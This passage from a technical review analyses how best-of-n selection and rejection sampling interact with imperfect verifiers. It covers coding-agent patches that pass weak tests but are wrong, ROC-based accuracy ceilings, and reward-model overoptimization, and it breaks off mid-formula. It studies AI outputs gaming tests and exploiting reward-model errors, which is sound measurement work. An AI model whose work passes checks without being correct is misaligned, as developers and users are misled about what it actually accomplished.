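Stricter tests find errors in patches that passed the original tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write faulty variants of each official fix that still passed the original tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 20%. On 53 of the 500 tasks, some new tests were at first too strict because they required incidental details of the official fix. Yu and colleagues corrected these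 tests, and with all 53 tasks left out, the strengthened tests still rejected 15% of the patches.

These errors affect agents' rankings as well as their scores. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An earlier study, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests and corrected the program that reads test results, which changed 24% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues' new tests lowered scores by an average of 16 points on a sample of 150 tasks from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

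The highest figure comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), which examined 1,854 passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on training tasks from SWE-Gym. A patch counted as wrong only if two stronger models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this standard, 26% of the patches were wrong, and the status of another 37% remained unclear.

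METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a broader standard. It asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written, and the agents had no chance to revise their work.

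These percentages can't be averaged, because the patches and the definitions of "wrong" differ. But they all show that the inflation Stroebl and colleagues found in short programs also occurs with much more capable agents.

### Whether weaker agents are still worse

The evidence that weaker models produce more false positives is thinner for agents. Yu and colleagues tested 29 models with the same simple agent software. The stricter tests rejected 21% to 23% of the passing patches from the four highest-scoring models and 24% to 30% of those from most of the others, calculated by dividing each model's loss of points by its original score. The trend is in the expected direction, but it is weak and has exceptions. For example, the stricter tests rejected 22% of the passing patches from gpt-oss-120b, which originally solved only 26% of the tasks.

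Weak models pass mostly easy tasks, so this comparison may understate the difference, and it doesn't establish whether the inequality holds. About 72% of GPT-4o's passing patches also passed the stricter tests, which is more than the 58% of all tasks that the best of the 29 models solved under those tests. But GPT-4o had passed only 23% of the tasks. Unlimited sampling would eventually produce passing patches for many of the remaining tasks, and a larger share of those patches would probably be wrong. Finding the limit of sampling would require checking many patches per task from both weak and strong agents with the stricter tests, which none of these audits did.

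Zhang and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation based on hard tasks. They sorted tasks by how many of eight patches passed. False positives made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every level, including tasks on which all eight passed. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, under 4% of accepted programs on easy tasks are wrong. One reason may be that lax tests make a task look easy, since wrong patches that pass count towards its pass rate. Another may be that some tests never run the code that a common mistake breaks, so a first attempt with that mistake is as likely to pass as an eighth. If so, stopping early gives less protection than it did on HumanEval, though the limit remains.

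Tests for software patches also reject correct work, which was not a concern in the HumanEval experiment. Zhang and colleagues judged that 55% of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they assessed had a test that would reject some reasonable fix. One task required a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the developers' exact sentence. All eight patches in one batch added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, while four others failed only that test. Sampling more patches on such a task raises the score by finding the right wording, even though the earlier patches already resolved the issue. A benchmark score can therefore be too low on some tasks and too high on others.

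### Tests written by models

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by models, which are the usual kind for a new bug. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automatically generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o, which was weaker at this task, 58 of 176 (33%) failed.

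The system could then revise its patches in response to the generated tests. Wu and colleagues report that the number of Claude's patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that were also correct by the benchmark's tests rose only from 179 to 187. A net 14 of the 22 additional patches were therefore wrong, compared with 13 of 22 for GPT-4o. Revising a patch isn't the same as sampling a new one, but here too the patches accepted later were correct much less often than those accepted earlier.

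Newer models write stricter tests, but not always better ones. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. Tests written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% and accepted 76%. If these average rates held on a task where one patch in five is correct, Bayes' rule implies that a patch that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct about 52% of the time, and one that passed Claude's about 42%. The stricter tests therefore set a higher limit on the accuracy of selected patches, but need almost twice as many draws to find a patch that passes. Both calculations assume the benchmarks' official tests are correct, although Lu and colleagues first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific.

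## The case that selection only brings out what the policy already does

On the third view, the main fact about selection is that even a perfect verifier can only choose among answers the policy has written. Best-of-n makes some of the policy's answers more likely and others less likely, but it can't make a rare answer common unless n is large.

### The n-fold limit

The point about rare answers has a short proof. Best-of-n can submit a particular answer only if at least one of the n candidates is that answer. If each candidate is that answer with probability q, the chance that at least one of them is can't exceed q added up n times. So

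probability of submitting an answer ≤ n × its probability under the policy.

A verifier choosing among n candidates can return a given answer at most n times as often as a random pick from the same candidates would. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove this limit in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Whenever the answer is among the candidates, a random pick lands on it at least one time in n, and the verifier can at best choose it every time. The proof doesn't depend on how the verifier chooses, so the limit holds for every verifier.

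Suppose a policy gives a particular answer once in 10,000 samples. With n = 16, best-of-n submits it at most 0.16% of the time, even with a perfect verifier. Submitting it half the time would take about 6,900 candidates. The same argument applies to any group of answers, such as all the correct ones, so selected accuracy can't exceed n times pass@1.

A similar limit applies to rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues note that its output follows the policy's distribution, restricted to the answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts one candidate in five, each acceptable answer becomes five times as likely, and a search takes five draws on average. If it accepts only an answer that the policy produces once in 10,000 draws, that answer becomes certain, but finding it takes 10,000 draws on average. Neither method multiplies an answer's probability by more than the number of draws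 used.

### Which answers gain and which lose

If we also assume that the verifier's score is continuous, so that no two candidates tie, we can calculate what happens to every answer. Let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the policy's answers. For a single candidate, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conversion to study selection without describing the answers themselves.

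The best of n candidates has a quantile below u only if all n of them do, and the probability of that is u^n. The derivative of u^n gives the new density, so best-of-n multiplies the density of answers at quantile u by

n·u^(n−1).

| Quantile of the answer's score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 0.04 |
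| 0.999 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 368 |
| 1 (the top score) | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

When the verifier picks the best of n = 16 answers, those in the top 17% by score become more likely and all others less likely. With n = 1,024, even an answer that scores higher than 99% of the others becomes nearly 30 times rarer, because the sample almost always includes a higher-scoring one. For a given n, how much an answer's probability changes depends only on its rank. A verifier that ranked answers alphabetically would therefore change the distribution just as much as an excellent one, without making the answers any better.

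### Measuring the change in nats

The usual measure of such a change is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution, where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the *nat*, which corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. A divergence of zero means that the distribution has not changed.

For best-of-n the ratio is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. The first term is the same for every answer. For the second, integration by parts shows that log u averages −1/n when u is the quantile of the best of n candidates. Hence

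KL divergence = log n − (n−1)/n.

The divergence is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.93 at n = 1,024. A selected answer is therefore, on geometric average, about 6 times as likely under selection as under the policy at n = 16, and about 377 times as likely at n = 1,024. Using 64 times as many samples adds only 4.1 nats because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Researchers who study reward models often plot reward against this divergence.

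Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound for a model with a finite number of possible answers. The bound is nearly exact when the candidates are almost certain to differ from one another, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely answer to be far below 1. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, their result implies an error below 0.0005 nats at n = 16.

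The formula can be badly wrong for short answers. If a policy gives only two answers, each half the time, selection can at most double the probability of one of them, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. A pass/fail verifier creates a similar ceiling. Beirami and colleagues show that rejection sampling has a divergence of log(1/acceptance rate), which is 1.39 nats if the verifier accepts a quarter of the candidates.

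Reinforcement learning can have the same target as selection. A common form rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for KL divergence from the original policy. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n with a randomly varying n comes within 0.007 nats of this solution when scores are uniformly distributed. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal solution approaches the rejection-sampling distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. Ideal training of this kind therefore also reweights the original policy's answers, though experiments are needed to show whether real training does more.

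### Sharpening

Even if selection only reweights a model's answers, the model can improve them by judging them itself, although processing its own outputs cannot create information it lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by separating what a model contains from what it can easily produce. Calculating the probability that a model gives to a finished answer is quick, but finding the most probable answer can be very slow, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

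For example, suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A program that always takes the most likely next word starts with A and produces one of the 6% answers. Drawing 16 candidates and keeping the one with the highest total probability finds the 40% answer 99.97% of the time.

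Huang and colleagues use *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. The score could be a grade the model gives when acting as a judge, but their theorems use the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. They call a new model *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the original model's most likely answer. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give that answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

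This works only if sampling comes across the answer in the first place. The condition uses a "coverage coefficient", which is the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of the original model's most likely answer).

This coefficient is the average number of draws needed to see that answer once, which is different from pass@k despite the name. If the answer has a probability of 1/4 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 502, almost all of it from the second half. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning a model on its own best-of-n answers comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can need fewer samples, under further assumptions about the model.

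The theorems do not establish whether the most likely answer is correct. In experiments with seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat taking the most likely word at each step. On competition mathematics, one of these models, Phi-3.5-Mini, tended to give correct solutions a higher probability than wrong ones. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model give that answer more consistently.

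Even with a separate verifier, the policy still has to give good answers often enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that every selection method's worst-case loss grows with the verifier's error and with the rarity of good answers. Suppose the only good answer appears once in 100 samples, and the verifier's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a mean squared error of 0.01. An error that small still allows the verifier to be completely wrong about the good answer if it is right about everything else. By the theorem, there are cases like this in which every method falls at least 0.25 short of the ideal.

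### Two readings of the same gain

People who accept this mathematics can still draw opposite conclusions from it. One is that selection reveals latent ability, since the correct answers came from the policy and pass@1 therefore understates what the model can do. The other is that selection hides unreliability, since the policy usually fails on these tasks and a high selected score obscures this.

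In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B plan responses to disasters by connecting specialised software tools, on 183 tasks. The first plan was correct on 107 tasks, and at least one of 34 plans was correct on 159. But with four or more plans to choose from, submitting the most frequent one gave a correct plan on 124 to 129 tasks.

On the first reading, the model can solve 159 tasks and needs a better verifier. But on 28 of those tasks, some wrong plan was more frequent than any correct one, so failure was the model's more typical behaviour. Of 60 such failures examined from experiments with two models, 57 involved a real mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, rather than a quibble about format. A verifier with access to the tools' specifications corrected 90 of the vote's errors but overturned 175 correct choices, so it couldn't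 turn the model's latent ability into better submissions.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that "latent" also applies both to a solution that appears once in five attempts and to one that appears once in 100,000. Sixteen samples would nearly always include the first and almost never the second. Some successes aren't evidence of ability, since a model that guesses at random among four options has 99% coverage with 16 samples.

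Failures can mislead too, because no finite number of them proves that a probability is zero. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Qu adds that a model may have every skill a solution needs without ever combining them in one attempt. Coverage then looks like zero, although the model may only need to learn to combine those skills.

The two readings mostly apply to different questions. Coverage is the relevant measure of whether a model could ever write a working cyberattack, since an attacker can try many times. For someone who will run the model once, with nobody checking the answer, the relevant measure is pass@1. The first reading is wrong if it implies that a user can count on a rare success, and the second is wrong if it implies that a low pass@1 proves the model lacks the ability.

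### Search and feedback between attempts

The n-fold limit assumes that the policy writes n whole answers independently. Beam search and other step-by-step methods don't work this way, because the steps they keep change what the policy samples next. The "greedy guided search" in *GPRM* (2026), a simple version, draws eight continuations at each step and keeps only one that the process verifier judged correct.

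Using the verifier to select after each step, instead of only among finished solutions, can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the policy gets each one right half the time if the earlier ones are right. It then writes a fully correct solution once in 1,024 attempts on average, so best-of-80 succeeds at most 7.8% of the time. The same 80 draws can be split into eight at each step. If the verifier always recognises a correct step, each step fails only when all eight draws are wrong, and the whole solution succeeds 96% of the time.

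The n-fold limit still applies to each step, with n = 8. But the factors multiply, and 8^10 is more than a billion, so the limit on the whole answer no longer matters in practice. The hardest step sets the practical limit. If the policy gets one step right only once in 10,000 times, eight draws produce a correct version of that step at most 0.08% of the time, and the whole solution can't succeed more often than that. The verifier must also be able to judge unfinished work. If it picks a wrong step one time in ten when a correct one is available, success in the original example falls from 96% to about a third. If it picks at random, success falls back to one in 1,024.

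Feedback between attempts is a bigger problem for the view that selection only brings out what the policy already does, because feedback can add information the policy didn't have. Suppose the task is to find a secret four-digit code. If a checker replies only "yes" or "no", 16 random guesses find the code 0.16% of the time. If it also replies "higher" or "lower", a model that halves the remaining range each time needs at most 14 guesses. Success now depends on how much each reply reveals and whether the model can use it, since a model that ignored the replies would still succeed only 0.16% of the time.

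Sriraman and Block proved that, for independent samples, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if the goal is to beat a fresh answer from the policy as often as possible. They left open what happens when later samples depend on earlier ones.

A system that its developers call a search may still be drawing independent samples. In the disaster-planning study, one "tree search" with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, found a correct plan on 153 of the 183 tasks, compared with 139 for ordinary sampling. But none of its plans depended on earlier ones, and ordinary sampling with the same prompt found a correct plan on 154, so the gain came from the prompt. With Qwen3.5-9B, a search that did build on earlier attempts found correct plans on 147 tasks in each of two runs, fewer than the 159 and 162 that independent sampling found at a similar cost.

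## How accuracy changes with n when the verifier makes mistakes

Coverage rises as n grows, but false positives can stop selected accuracy from rising with it. Dorner and colleagues found that, for a single task whose answers are either right or wrong, selected accuracy can climb to 100%, level off below that, or rise and then fall, depending on p and the verifier's ROC curve.

### An ROC curve from 100 scored answers

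Suppose a policy answers one question 100 times and gets it right 30 times, so p is 0.3. A judge model scores each answer out of 10 and uses only four different scores. In each row, the last four columns give the result of accepting every answer with at least that row's score.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | T | F | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 7 | 50% | 10% | 68% | 4.5 |
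| 7 | 6 | 7 | 70% | 20% | 60% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 21 | 90% | 50% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 35 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1 |

With a threshold of 7, for instance, the judge accepts 21 of the 30 correct answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so T is 70% and F is 20%. Each threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, and a threshold that rejects everything gives the origin. Straight lines join the points, which Dorner and colleagues show is correct when best-of-n breaks ties at random.

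The last two columns come from the earlier formulas for rejection sampling. Accuracy is T·p / (T·p + F·(1 − p)), and the average number of draws is 1 divided by that denominator. At a threshold of 9 the denominator is 0.15 + 0.07, or 0.22, so a search takes 4.5 draws on average and ends with a correct answer 68% of the time. For this judge, each stricter threshold requires more draws and gives higher accuracy. Since the judge never scores an answer above 9, rejection sampling with it can't do better than 68%.

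### Best-of-n on the same curve

Best-of-n has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve:

accuracy = 1 − n·(1 − p)·∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)·(1 − F) + p·(1 − T(F)).

The part after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any given candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, F is the share of the policy's wrong answers that score higher, and F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first term of ψ is the probability that another candidate is wrong and scores lower, and the second is the probability that it is correct and scores lower. The wrong candidate wins if all n − 1 others score lower, which happens with probability ψ(F)^(n−1), and the integral averages this over F. The factor n is there because any of the n candidates could be the wrong winner. With a perfect verifier, T is always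 1 and the formula reduces to the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the judge in the table, this gives 42.6% at n = 2, 55.5% at n = 4, 64.4% at n = 8 and 67.7% at n = 16. Rejection sampling, with an average of 4.5 draws, did slightly better than best-of-16.

Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. In best-of-n, a candidate has to score higher than the n − 1 others, so the threshold for accepting it varies from batch to batch. Best-of-n accepts a poor answer when the whole batch is poor, and discards good answers when the batch has several. Rejection sampling with the same average number of draws uses a fixed threshold, which one candidate in n passes on average. When the curve is concave, the low thresholds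 in best-of-n let in more wrong answers than the high ones keep out, so a fixed threshold does better. To use this result, though, a developer has to know where to set the threshold for each task.

### The ceiling

As n grows, the winner comes from higher and higher in the range of scores, so only the strict end of the curve matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, then T is about s·F for very small F. Putting s·F for T in the rejection-sampling formula makes F cancel, leaving

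ceiling = s·p / (s·p + 1 − p).

Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-n and rejection sampling share this limit. It may also apply to reinforcement learning against the same verifier, because the ideal solution of that training can approach the rejection-sampling distribution. The formula is easier to read as odds. At p = 0.3, a random answer is right with odds of 3 to 7, and selection can multiply those odds by at most the slope, s. The judge in the table has a slope of 5, so its limit is 15 to 7, or 68% accuracy. A slope of 10 raises the limit to 81%, and a slope of 40 raises it to 94%.

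Reaching 95% accuracy takes a far better verifier when the task is hard. The required slope is about 44 when p is 0.3 and about 930 when p is 0.02.

For a verifier that only passes or fails answers, s is T/F, so a majority vote of several judges raises the ceiling only if it raises that ratio. Iyengar tested this on recorded answers from a 2024 model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with eight language models as judges. On the competition problems of MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio fell slightly because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls instead of one raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

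The one exception to the ceiling is when some correct answers outscore every wrong one. The curve then starts above the origin, and the limit is 100%. Suppose 3% of the policy's answers are correct and get a 10, and no wrong answer ever gets a 10. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 10 is then always right, after 33 draws on average. Best-of-n can fail only if none of its candidates gets a 10, which has a probability of 0.97^n, or less than 1% from n = 152 onward. Proof checkers meet this condition. For other verifiers it is hard to confirm, because a developer who has seen no wrong answer with a 10 may not have looked at enough wrong answers.

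### What the second sample reveals

The gain from n = 1 to n = 2 is simple to work out. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and then any choice is right. With probability 2p(1 − p) one is correct and the other wrong, and the verifier picks the correct one with some probability A. Subtracting the accuracy of a single sample gives

gain = p² + 2p(1 − p)·A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

A, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For the judge in the table, A is 0.8, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 12.6 points. The gain is zero for a verifier that scores at random (A = 0.5) and 21 points for a perfect one (A = 1).

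The gain from the first extra sample thus depends on the area under the whole curve, while the ceiling depends on the curve's slope at a single point. Verifiers with the same area can have different slopes there, and vice versa. Two more judges, B and C, score the same 100 answers as the first judge, now called A. All three have an area of exactly 0.8.

| Score group | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
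|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15 correct, 7 wrong | 12 correct, 2 wrong | 0 correct, 1 wrong |
| Second | 6 correct, 7 wrong | 15 correct, 30 wrong | 20 correct, 10 wrong |
| Third | 6 correct, 21 wrong | 3 correct, 38 wrong | 10 correct, 38 wrong |
| Fourth | 3 correct, 35 wrong | none | 0 correct, 21 wrong |

If the policy keeps producing answers in these proportions, best-of-n has the following accuracy:

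| n | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 56.3% | 53.6% |
| 8 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| 16 | 67.7% | 81.0% | 56.6% |
| 64 | 68.2% | 85.7% | 35.0% |
| Limit | 68.2% | 85.7% | 0% |

A developer who stopped at n = 4 would see little reason to prefer any of them. By n = 16, A and B are 13 points apart, and C's accuracy is already falling.

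### Why small n can't predict large n

Dorner and colleagues proved this. Suppose someone has measured best-of-n accuracy for every n up to some maximum, as precisely as they like, and the true limit is below 100%. Then there are two other possible verifiers that match all those measurements to within any chosen margin, one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy eventually reaches 100%. If the developer knows that the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall, but the measurements still don't rule out a limit of 100%. A similar result holds for rejection sampling, where the match at small budgets can be exact.

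The proof changes the curve only where the score threshold is highest. Suppose two verifiers differ only in how they treat the highest-scoring ten-thousandth of wrong answers and the correct answers that score as high. At p = 0.3 and n = 16, their accuracies can differ by at most 16 × 0.7 × 0.0001, or about 0.1 percentage points, because a batch of 16 almost never contains one of those wrong answers. A batch of a million would contain about 70 of them, and the result would depend on whether any correct answer scores higher than all of them.

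The theorem shows that verifiers can behave this differently at their highest scores, but it doesn't establish that real ones often do, and some extrapolations have worked. Iyengar fitted power laws to selected accuracy on programming competition problems from CodeContests, using 8 to 64 samples per task and the problems' public tests as the verifier. The forecasts for up to 8,192 samples missed by 2.8 points on average. But those tests rarely accept wrong programs. With a simulated verifier that had a fixed false positive rate, power laws fitted to 32 samples kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, and missed by 7.6 points. A forecast that included the verifier's measured error rates missed by 1.9 points.

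### When accuracy falls

Judge C does badly because it gives its highest score only to a wrong answer. The judge picks well among the other answers when n is small, because the wrong one rarely appears, but at large n it nearly always appears and the judge selects it.

On the ROC curve, such a judge produces a flat stretch at the strict end, followed by a steeper one, so the curve isn't concave. The slope at any point measures how common correct answers are relative to wrong ones at that score. If the curve is concave, a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be right. Adding candidates never lowers the winning score, so accuracy can't fall in that case. Dorner and colleagues conclude that more sampling can hurt only if the curve is not concave. This holds for answers that are simply right or wrong, and graded quality needs a separate analysis. Accuracy may not fall even when the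 curve isn't concave, since the non-concave part may be too small or in a place where it has little effect.

A verifier can have such a curve without making any single outrageous mistake. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n accuracy improves at first because of the difference in averages. It then falls toward zero as n grows, because the wrong answers' greater variation produces the highest scores. If the two groups vary equally, accuracy tends to 100% because correct answers score higher on average, although it does so much more slowly than with a perfect verifier. In that case the slope at the origin is infinite, so there is no lower ceiling.

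They also estimate when the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, which is at roughly

n = exp(d² / 2v²),

where d is the difference between the two average scores and v is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is twice v, the turning point is at about 7 samples. If d is four times v, it is at about 3,000. A developer who tests a few dozen samples would notice the first decline and miss the second.

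To see whether real scores look like this, Yano and colleagues had six reward models score up to 10,000 recorded answers per problem, all from models released in 2024 or earlier. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on 89% of problems, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some combinations of policy and reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. Real scores only approximate bell curves, so unequal variation suggests that accuracy may fall but doesn't prove that it will.

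### Tests on mathematics problems

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas on individual questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025 and had other models score the answers from 0 to 10. They used these scored answers to estimate p and the ROC curve, predicted the accuracy of both selection methods, and compared the predictions with simulated selections. On one question they examined closely, the predictions were off by less than one percentage point. But the simulations reused the answers from which the curve had been estimated, so the agreement is better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the formulas can predict results on new samples.

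On one question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to n = 3 and then diverged, so results at small n did not predict results at larger n. The verifiers' ROC curves were similar at lenient thresholds but had different slopes at the origin, as the theory predicts. On another question, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n with the same compute, even though one verifier's curve was not entirely concave.

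They then ran both methods on all of GSM8K's test questions and on MATH-500, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. To limit compute, they capped rejection sampling at 25 draws per question and counted the question as a failure if the verifier accepted none of them. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but the larger one did better as the budget grew. A developer who tested only small budgets might have chosen the cheaper 4-billion-parameter verifier without seeing this difference.

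### From one task to a dataset

The theorems apply to individual tasks, and only some of them extend to averages across tasks. If every task's curve is concave, accuracy can't fall with n on any task, so the average can't fall either. Rejection sampling's advantage isn't guaranteed to hold on average. The proof compares the two methods using equal compute on each task, but a single threshold for the whole dataset leads to few draws on some tasks and many on others. Rejection sampling's lead on GSM8K and MATH-500 is therefore an empirical result that may not hold for other models or datasets.

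The ceiling formula also gives the wrong result if a developer applies it to averages across tasks. Suppose p is 0.5 on one task and 0.1 on another, with a slope of 10 on both. The ceilings are 91% and 53%, which average 72%. Applying the formula to the mean success rate, 0.3, would give 81%.

Pooling the verifier's scores across tasks adds another error. Verifiers tend to give higher scores on easy tasks, where more answers are right, so a pooled ROC curve partly measures how well the verifier recognises easy tasks. Recognising easy tasks doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same task. For a model that scored software patches on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an area under the curve of 0.79 on pooled scores but 0.75 within tasks. By the formula for the second sample, the pooled figure would overstate the gain on a given task by 16%. The error was larger on GPQA, where pooled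 error rates predicted that nine judge calls per answer would add 10 points at n = 64, but they added 4.8.

Even with a perfect verifier, n attempts per problem don't fully determine a dataset's coverage at more than n attempts, however many problems it has (*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, 2026). In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), one common way of extrapolating coverage often predicted success rates above 100%.

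### Checking the highest scores

Whether more sampling will help depends on the strict end of the curve, so the most useful measurement is how often the verifier is wrong among its highest scores. Assuming a distribution for those scores is a poor substitute for measuring them. When Iyengar forecast best-of-n on SWE-bench Verified, replacing the measured extremes of the score distribution with those of a bell curve changed the forecast from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

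The developer also has to measure the ROC curve on answers from the policy that will be deployed, because a curve measured on one model's mistakes can be far too favourable for another's. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Accepted programs from weak models are still wrong more often, because weak models write many more wrong programs.

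This doesn't have to take much checking by hand. At n = 1,000, the winner comes from the top 0.5% of the policy's scores 99% of the time. So a developer could draw 10,000 candidates on a task, score them automatically, and have an expert or a stricter set of tests check only the top 50. If 15 of the 50 are wrong, accuracy at n = 1,000 is probably near 70%, and a larger n may not help. If none is wrong, the true error rate among such answers could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The developer also can't learn much from those 50 answers about accuracy at n = 100,000, because the winner there would usually score higher than any of them.

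## How learned reward models are exploited at large n

A learned reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, which favors those scored too high, so the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. When several firms bid for an oil field, each using its own estimate of the field's value, the firm that overestimated the most tends to win and pay too much.

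Suppose quality and the reward model's error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The best of 10 candidates then scores 2.2 above average, but its quality is only 1.1 above average. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 above average, and its quality is 2.3 above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the share of a high score that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus error. Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising with n, but so does the gap between score and quality. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest scores than elsewhere.

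### A rare answer that always wins

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time. The reward model ranks every correct answer above almost every wrong one, but one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that it ranks first. A random correct answer still outscores a random wrong one 99.8% of the time, so this reward model would look excellent on most tests.

| n | Bad answer is in the pool | Submitted answer is correct |
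|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The second column is 1 − 0.999^n. Accuracy peaks at n = 9, and by n = 1,000 it is lower than for a single sample. A developer who checked 100 random answers by hand would have a 90% chance of not seeing the bad answer.

### Gao and colleagues' stand-in for human judgement

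Measuring this decline on real tasks requires a very large number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the best of n answers from a GPT-3 policy, and the gold model scored that answer. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. It can't detect the gold model's own errors about what people want.

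As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following the curve

gain in gold score = d(a − b·d),

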